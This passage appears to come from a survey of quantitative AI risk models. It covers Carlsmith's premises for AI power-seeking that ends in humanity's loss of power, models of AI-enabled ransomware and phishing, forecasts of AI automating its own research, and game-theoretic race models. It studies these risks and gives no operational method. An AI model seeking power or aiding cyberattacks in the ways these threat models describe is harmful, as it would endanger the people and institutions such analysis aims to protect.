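*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier, Englander and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger map. It extends an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disputes in AI safety, using a literature review and conversations with experts. It covers what can be learned about AI from analogies such as human evolution, the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly progress might come, whether training could produce an AI with goals of its own, how much safety research would help, and how people might lose control.

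The map represents a dispute as a node that can feed into several others. Someone who changes their mind about how suddenly AI will improve can trace the effect on whether safety researchers will have time to test their methods, and from there to the chance of losing control. The team built the map in software that can accept probabilities, but they published mainly the structure, with no headline estimate of the risk. A large map represents the debate more faithfully than a model with six boxes, but it needs far more numbers to produce an estimate.

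Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the opposite approach. It reduces the argument to six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

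| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
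| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. Splitting the estimate into premises makes it easy to update. A reader who thinks events have already made the first two premises true can set them to 100 percent, and the original numbers for the other four then give 10 percent. Reviewers of the report who estimated the same premises reached totals from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, a range too wide to guide a decision.

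### Do long chains give low answers?

Critics say such chains make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver, an election forecaster, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 percent chance at each stage gave Trump an overall chance of about 2 percent, but he won the nomination the next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used this example to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

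The chance that a series of events all happen is exactly the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, so any error comes from the numbers people put in. Six steps at 80 percent each give 26 percent. If someone splits every step in two, the average has to rise to 89 percent for the answer to stay the same. People who dislike writing down high probabilities may keep using 80 percent, which gives 7 percent.

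They may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and so estimate every step as if it took place in today's world. Carlsmith's fifth premise, for example, applies only in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world the systems are clearly capable and the safeguards clearly inadequate, which should raise the estimate, but a disaster on that scale might also provoke a forceful response, which should lower it.

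A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out people using AI to build weapons, for example. If a second, independent route also had a 5 percent chance, the total would be nearly 10 percent. Jackson and colleagues report the same concern among participants in their workshop, who thought current risk models may give only lower bounds because they cover so few scenarios.

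One reply is that guesses not broken into steps are biased too, in the other direction. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. One group considered a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave higher estimates than a group that considered a break alone. The combination can't be more likely, since the invasion is an extra condition, but the added detail made the story more convincing. Stories about AI takeover can be convincing in the same way, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good corrective.

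The result also depends on which outcome the analyst splits up. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. Listing those things and multiplying their probabilities would make survival look unlikely, for the same reason that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look unlikely. An analyst can try both versions, and if the chances of catastrophe and survival do not add up to one, at least some of the numbers are wrong.

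Assuming independence can lower or raise the result. If the events tend to happen together, it lowers the result at an AND gate, as in the stolen model example, and raises it at an OR gate. For instance, two independent routes with a 50 percent chance each give a total of 75 percent, but if both depend on the same breakthrough, the total may be only 50 percent.

Barrett and Baum used Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for the missing routes, giving several parts of their tree a branch for everything unlisted.

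A low probability calculated by multiplying the probabilities of many steps is therefore weak evidence of safety, although the objection does not show that the risk is high. An analyst should at least compare the result with that of a version that has two or three steps, and ask which other routes lead to the same outcome. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, go further and argue that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own to give deep insight into catastrophic AI risk, because that risk involves interacting technical, economic and political factors. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends ways of handling uncertainty that do not require a probability.

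### Cyberattacks as a test case

The data on cybercrime are better because attacks happen every day and victims sometimes report their losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-enabled attacks, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

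In one scenario, criminals break into a small company through a flaw in its public web application, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk without useful help from AI. They assumed ten groups each making 200 attempts a year. They divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. This gives 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

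To check whether this was plausible, they extended the ransoms implied by the model to an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals, which gave about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. No equivalent figure exists for checking models of AI takeover.

The team then estimated how much AI changes each factor. They used two tests of hacking ability: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They asked nine cybersecurity experts questions such as how likely a given step would be to succeed if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task. The experts covered only the ransomware scenario above, for which each made 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts.

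A Bayesian network then combined the estimates, with the test scores as the starting nodes. This captures one important common cause, because a more capable AI improves many steps of an attack at once. If an attack has six steps, raising each step's chance of success from 60 to 70 percent raises the whole attack's chance from 5 to 12 percent. But the scores don't capture every connection between steps. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Modelling the connections is laborious, since ten parameters have 45 pairs.

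With the best AI scores available in October 2025, the models gave a higher risk than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. None of the four factors was consistently the most important. Murray and colleagues also examined whether AI would let criminals move on to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure.

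Some of these results reflect the method more than they reflect crime. The two scenarios in which risk fell were ransomware against large companies and espionage by a state. The simulated experts explained that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very high values. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

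The biggest increase was in email fraud, yet neither test measures the ability to deceive people. The estimate therefore depends little on the test scores and mainly on a plausible general premise supplied by the language model, that AI is good at writing personalised emails.

The uncertainty is large even in the ransomware scenario. With AI at the October 2025 level, the simulated experts' estimates gave a most likely annual loss of about $103 million, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and think the models are better suited to comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. AI has become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the results for the hypothetical AI are probably more relevant now.

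The models would tend to overestimate risk because they assume that attackers can get around any restrictions on the AI and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. They can also underestimate risk, because they multiply a baseline for each type of attack, and an attack that does not yet exist has a baseline of zero. The method can therefore show AI making existing crimes worse, but it leaves out new ones.

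Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) include defences in their model from the start. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they use phishing as a case study and build a Bayesian network to estimate whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Their model represents the wider contest between attackers and defenders, whereas Murray and colleagues follow one attack step by step. It is also harder to supply with data, because information about how well defences work against AI-assisted attackers is scarce.

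### The EU's code of practice

Risk modelling has become part of regulation. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. The code lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

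For each risk, signatories first develop scenarios of how the harm could happen. Measure 3.3 of the code then requires them to model the risk using methods that are at least state of the art. The modelling must build on those scenarios and take into account the other evidence they have gathered, including the results of testing the AI model. Under a separate measure, they estimate how probable and severe the harm is. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

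The code does not require a fault tree, a Bayesian network or any other particular method. A company may express its estimate as a range of probabilities and damages, or with a word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable for loss of control, where a precise figure would mostly be invented. But it makes companies' estimates hard to compare, because two companies could use the same word for very different levels of risk.

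Jackson and colleagues suggest that regulators should expect several models of the same risk, which may identify the same safeguard as best even if their estimates of the damage differ. But a company that wants to show its risk is acceptably low needs an upper bound on that risk, and a model built from a handful of chosen scenarios is more likely to give a lower bound.

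## Feedback models of AI speeding up AI research

AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help them more. This feedback loop largely determines how fast events could move, but neither a fault tree nor a standard Bayesian network can represent it. Modellers instead use equations that describe how quantities change over time.

### Stocks, flows and loops

The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at MIT in the 1950s, and the world model in *The Limits to Growth* came out of that work. A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which are the rates at which stocks change. The water in a bath is a stock, and the rate at which water comes out of the tap is a flow. Feedback occurs when the size of a stock affects its own flow. Money in a savings account earns interest, and the larger balance then earns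 more interest.

A causal loop diagram would mark a savings account as a reinforcing loop, but it would not show how the balance grows. At a fixed interest rate of 5 percent, the balance doubles about every 14 years. If the bank raised the rate as the balance grew, each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the bank lowered the rate, the balance would still grow, but each doubling would take longer. All three are reinforcing loops, and much of the argument about AI speeding up AI research is about which of these patterns the research would follow.

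The main stock in models of AI research is software efficiency, S, which measures how much an AI company gets out of each unit of computing power, or compute. If a new training method produces an equally good AI with half the compute, S has doubled. Multiplying compute by S gives effective compute, which modellers use as a rough measure of how capable the best AI is. Research is the flow that raises S, and a more capable AI can do more of the research, which creates a feedback loop.

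### When the loop accelerates

Thomas Kwa set out one of the simplest versions in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Software efficiency grows at the rate

S′ = R × S^(1−β),

where R is the amount of research and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, R/S^β. If β were zero, a steady research effort would produce steady percentage growth. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient is twice as hard to improve by a further 1 percent, because 4^0.5 is 2. The economist Charles Jones had used an equation of this form in the 1990s to explain why countries need more and more researchers to keep their economies growing at the same rate.

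Research takes both labour and compute, and Kwa writes R as labour^α × compute^ζ. The exponent α is below 1 because twice as many researchers do not get twice as much done. Now suppose that AI does all the research labour and the number of computers is fixed. When S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI labour, so R grows as S^α. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

S′/S = k × S^(α−β),

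where k is a constant. Growth accelerates only if α is greater than β. Kwa's note does not state this condition, because people always keep part of the work in that model, but the condition follows from the equations.

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the previous one. The table shows one case in which the doublings get shorter and one in which they get longer, both starting with a six-month doubling.

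| Doubling | Months if α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 | Months if α = 0.3 and β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 3rd | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| 4th | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 18.2 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 72.8 |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 23 months in the accelerating case and 23 years in the other. The accelerating equation implies infinitely many doublings within 25 months, which is impossible, so it must stop applying at some point as software nears its limits. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, estimates that these limits are far away, and that an AI trained with 10^28 operations could become about 10,000 times more efficient to train before it learned as efficiently as a human. Further gains might be possible after that.

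Progress can be dangerously fast even while it is slowing down, because automating AI research also gives it an initial jump in speed. The Forethought analysis estimates that full automation would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If the decelerating case in the table began with an eightfold jump, its first doubling would take about three weeks, and all ten doublings would take just under three years. Knowing whether α > β, the condition for progress to keep speeding up, is therefore not enough to tell whether governments would have time to respond.

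### Earlier models

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model was an influential early attempt to put this loop into a forecast. It built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train an AI that could transform the economy. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The user sets the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20 percent of these tasks and one that can do them all. As effective compute rises through this gap, AI takes over more tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute rise faster.

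With Davidson's preferred values, AI reached human level in about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), both Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, also models the wider economy. As AI does more of the world's work, output rises, and investors put part of the extra output into chips, data centres and AI research. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do still more work. In models of a single company, the modeller usually sets the growth of compute in advance, but in GATE it depends on how useful AI has become.

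The economic loop is slower than the software loop because people have to build factories and power stations, but it supplies the extra computers that the software loop might lack. In GATE, AI reaches human level in 2034 under the median parameters. GATE and Davidson's model both continue past the point when AI does all AI research, but their developers did not claim that the models describe that period well.

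### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project designed its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, to cover that period in more detail. The model uses the same equations to follow the leading AI company through the automation of coding, the automation of research judgement, and finally self-improvement without human researchers.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises, and the company divides its programmers and AI systems optimally among the tasks. The resulting coding labour and the compute available for experiments together determine how many experiments the company can run. The stage ends with an "automated coder". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define this as an AI so valuable that the leading company would rather fire all its human software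 engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Further improvements in coding help less and less, because even programmers who write code instantly must wait for experiments to finish running. The second stage therefore concerns research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the model, a median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher in the top 0.1 percent has a taste of 3.7, so each experiment the top researcher chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. The taste of AI systems improves with effective compute, and they replace the researchers they outperform. The company's average taste rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then quickly once AI outperforms most of them. This stage ends when a superhuman AI researcher makes all the company's human researchers unnecessary.

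In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so research can speed up even if the number of experiments stays the same. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste alone produces accelerating growth if m is greater than β. This is the same condition as before, with taste in place of labour.

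With Eli Lifland's December 2025 parameters, 38 percent of the simulations met this condition. In the median case, each doubling of research speed would have taken 20 percent longer than the last if only taste had improved. But the company's compute also kept growing, and the median simulation went from automated coder to superintelligence in five years.

The original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to make the estimate, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift,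 the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

Uplift also allows a forecast from only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. All three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates in the full model. The August version also gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability, because it took into account that a company must train a new AI before benefiting from better software.

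### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa considered the AI Futures Model too complicated and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. The simpler version keeps the basic loop, in which effective compute automates research and research improves software.

| Feature | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Research taste | A separate skill that keeps improving beyond the human range | Omitted |
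| Automation | AI eventually does all the coding | AI approaches 100 percent of research tasks but never reaches it |
| Substitution between tasks | More work on one task makes up slightly for less on another | None |
| Time horizon | Originally used to set the requirement for an automated coder | Omitted |
| Labour and compute | A shortage of compute limits what more labour can achieve | More labour always helps, with diminishing returns |

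Kwa models automation with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100.

With Kwa's parameter ranges, the median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. Research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. When Kwa published, the AI Futures Model's developers expected the automated coder to arrive between about 2030 and 2032, so leaving out most of that model's parameters made little difference to the date.

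Rough arithmetic shows why. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could then do about 38 percent of research tasks, and reaching 99 percent would require about two million times as much effective compute. At 13-fold growth a year, that takes a little under six years, until late 2031, without any acceleration. In the full simulation, automation speeds up research, but slower compute growth and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas roughly offset this, so the date hardly changes.

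The two models' agreement is therefore evidence that the forecast does not depend on details such as research taste. It is weaker evidence that the date is right, because Kwa took many of the inputs from earlier models, and a mistake in the assumed growth of effective compute would shift both forecasts.

The models also differ on what happens once AI does most research tasks. In Kwa's model, 1/(1 − f) then grows roughly as effective compute to the power v, a number between 0.24 and 0.67 that measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. With fixed compute and a fixed human staff, progress would accelerate only if αv were greater than β. The largest value of αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest β is 0.3, so progress cannot keep accelerating under those conditions. The rapid progress in Kwa's simulations also depends on continued growth in compute. Kwa therefore presents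 the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, and accepts that progress afterwards could be faster if AI develops superhuman research taste.

### The forecast for 2027

New evidence in November 2026 moved the expected date forward by years. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic studying how much its AI was speeding up its research. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that they found Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

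Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

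In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's results as showing that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

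Lifland and colleagues updated the AI Futures Model by filtering the runs of its Monte Carlo simulation, each of which produces a path showing how AI develops over time. They left the parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the paths that matched an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date at which these paths reached a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because most paths that passed the November test had risen more steeply, and the second test favoured those with a gentler rise.

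Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from evidence if the equations are roughly right and only the parameters are uncertain. But even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The surviving paths are therefore unusual for the model, and some may match the evidence for the wrong reason. If the equations themselves are wrong, every surviving path is wrong in the same way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no firm conclusion. In the median surviving path, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is easier to check than a date.

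The group supports its forecast with extrapolations as well as filtering. A straight-line extrapolation of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations includes further acceleration from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But they all rely on a short run of data, much of it from one company, so their agreement does not rule out a shared error.

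The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent. He points out that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can greatly change when things happen, as the table of doubling times also shows.

### Compute as a bottleneck

An AI company with unlimited AI labour might still lack the computers to test its ideas. In Kwa's model, more labour always speeds up research, although by less and less. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* instead uses a formula from economics that allows for a ceiling, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights, it is

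Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is AI labour, all set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour increases, and Y approaches a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ at −1, progress can never go more than twice as fast as today. With ρ at −0.15, which is close to the median in the AI Futures Model, the maximum is about 100.

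Such a ceiling would stop the acceleration even if ideas did not get harder to find. Once research reached the ceiling, it could not grow further with compute fixed, and β would make the growth rate fall. But a ceiling of 100 would take effect only after a very large speed-up, and a company could raise it by buying more computers.

Current data can rule out only low ceilings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Capability depends on both training compute and software. Because growth in training compute did not speed up, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of this AI caused. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. This would make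 a ceiling of 2 unlikely, unless much of the gain came from giving experiments more compute.

A ceiling of 100 would have had almost no visible effect so far. With ten times the labour, the formula with ρ at −0.15 gives a pace of 2.9, while a version with no ceiling gives 3.2. With a million times the labour, the two versions give 46 and 1,000. METR's researchers did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but they could not have detected a ceiling this high at the present speed-up.

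The AI Futures Model also includes a way around the ceiling, because research taste multiplies the value of experiments. AI that chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much out of the same computers. The disagreement then depends on how far taste can improve. In the model, a researcher at the top 0.1 percent level chooses experiments about 3.7 times as valuable as a median researcher's. The model's assumptions imply that a researcher three times as far above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable (3.7 cubed). No human researcher has ever been that exceptional, so the figure is an extrapolation. If taste levels off soon after passing the human range, a shortage of compute will stop the acceleration.

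### Ideas that get harder to find

All these models include diminishing returns, and the dispute is over how steeply returns diminish. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* weighs the feedback loop against the tendency of researchers to make the easiest discoveries first. If β is greater than α, the difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the feedback loop. Software then keeps improving, but its progress stops accelerating once AI has taken over the research.

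Estimates of α/β fall on both sides of 1, the value above which progress accelerates. Forethought's analysis of the size of an intelligence explosion estimates r, which corresponds to α/β, at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60 percent chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and β at least 0.3, so α/β is almost always below 1. The estimates differ partly because they count labour differently. Forethought's allows for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, while Kwa deliberately left out superhuman research taste. Someone who expects AI mainly to add researchers of ordinary ability should therefore expect the loop to slow down, while someone who expects the researchers to keep getting better has reason to expect acceleration.

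The growing difficulty of finding new ideas also affects progress before full automation. Cotra notes that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that several months into the acceleration at Anthropic, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold rather than 4 to 9 times. Anthropic employees informally estimate that the company's best internal AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If that figure stopped rising, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate.

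### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law gives sceptics another reason to expect a limit. If people must always do 5 percent of the work, automating the rest can make labour at most 20 times as productive, however good the AI becomes. With α at 0.3, a 20-fold gain would make research only 2.5 times as fast. The remaining tasks might be ones that AI does badly or that a company refuses to hand over, such as deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on training a new AI.

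AI research can keep accelerating without full automation if the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking, though it would stop accelerating if that share became fixed. The important question is therefore how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks. In Kwa's model, which never reaches full automation, the falling human share keeps adding to the speed of research, but the effect is modest. With α at 0.3, a fall from half to a hundredth makes research about three times as fast. Most of the several-hundredfold rise in research output by 2035 comes from growth in compute.

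Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is harder to automate than forecasters think. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while the work of a research company is messier. Naam cites OpenAI data on tasks its researchers gave to AI. In these data, the length of task that AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027* implied, and the gap was widening. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizons, including the original AI Futures Model, but a weaker one to the November forecast, which relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's AI has improved overall.

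Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so Naam uses little data from the company, and the evidence for resistance and for acceleration comes largely from different companies. If tasks that are hard to automate were starting to limit progress at Anthropic, its overall progress would level off, though its employees might still report rising productivity on the work that AI can do. But METR found that AI's contribution to the acceleration was still growing in October 2026.

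## Game-theoretic models of rival developers

Feedback models take a company's research effort as given, but a company decides how fast to go partly by watching its rivals. Game theory studies such decisions. A game consists of players (here companies or countries), the choices open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, though all the players may dislike the result.

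Suppose two equally skilled developers race for a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or rush. If both are careful, the AI is safe and each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it is sure to win the race, but there is a 30 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster and nobody gets anything. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning, with the same 30 percent risk of disaster. The table shows each developer's expected payoff.

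| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 5 | 0 |
| Rush | 7 | 3.5 |

Rushing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to rush, although both would do better if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk from rushing is 60 percent instead of 30, rushing alone yields only 4, so neither of two careful developers has a reason to rush. But a developer that expects its rival to rush will still rush, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. There are now two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both rush, and a developer will be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too.

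Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Developers need enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, although credible reassurance might be enough in the more dangerous version of the game.

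### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. A team therefore does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

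Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e), the highest it can keep without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. Halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20 percent.

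Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know no team's capability, not even their own. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that capability matters more than risk-taking. For teams that know no capabilities, a small cut in safety of size ε raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. With n teams, the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas for the three cases give the following risks of disaster.

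| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety would be to their advantage. If every team's capability is public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. If teams know only their own capability, a team takes risks when its capability is low, but such a team seldom wins.

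Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private. With e at 0.25 and μ at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 42 percent with public information and 73 percent with private. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because the winner is more likely to be highly skilled. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. In the other two information cases, extra teams never reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging teams and building trust between them.

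"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) assumes in one case that a team doesn't know its own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption was more plausible then than it is now, when companies regularly test their systems against one another's. The model also leaves out time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so the model cannot show how long a race lasts or what a delay would achieve.

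### A race through takeoff

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a time dimension. Three identical labs go through a takeoff, each dividing its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and each lab chooses a constant share for capability research. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of these choices, and research becomes ten times as productive by the end because better AI helps with it.

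The model has two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both, as in Gan's single-lab model. Going slower gives this knowledge more time to build up before each advance but prolongs exposure to existing systems. With Gan's parameters, the added knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it, so delay reduces the risk overall.

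The three labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. Arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning, but a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other still wins only 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

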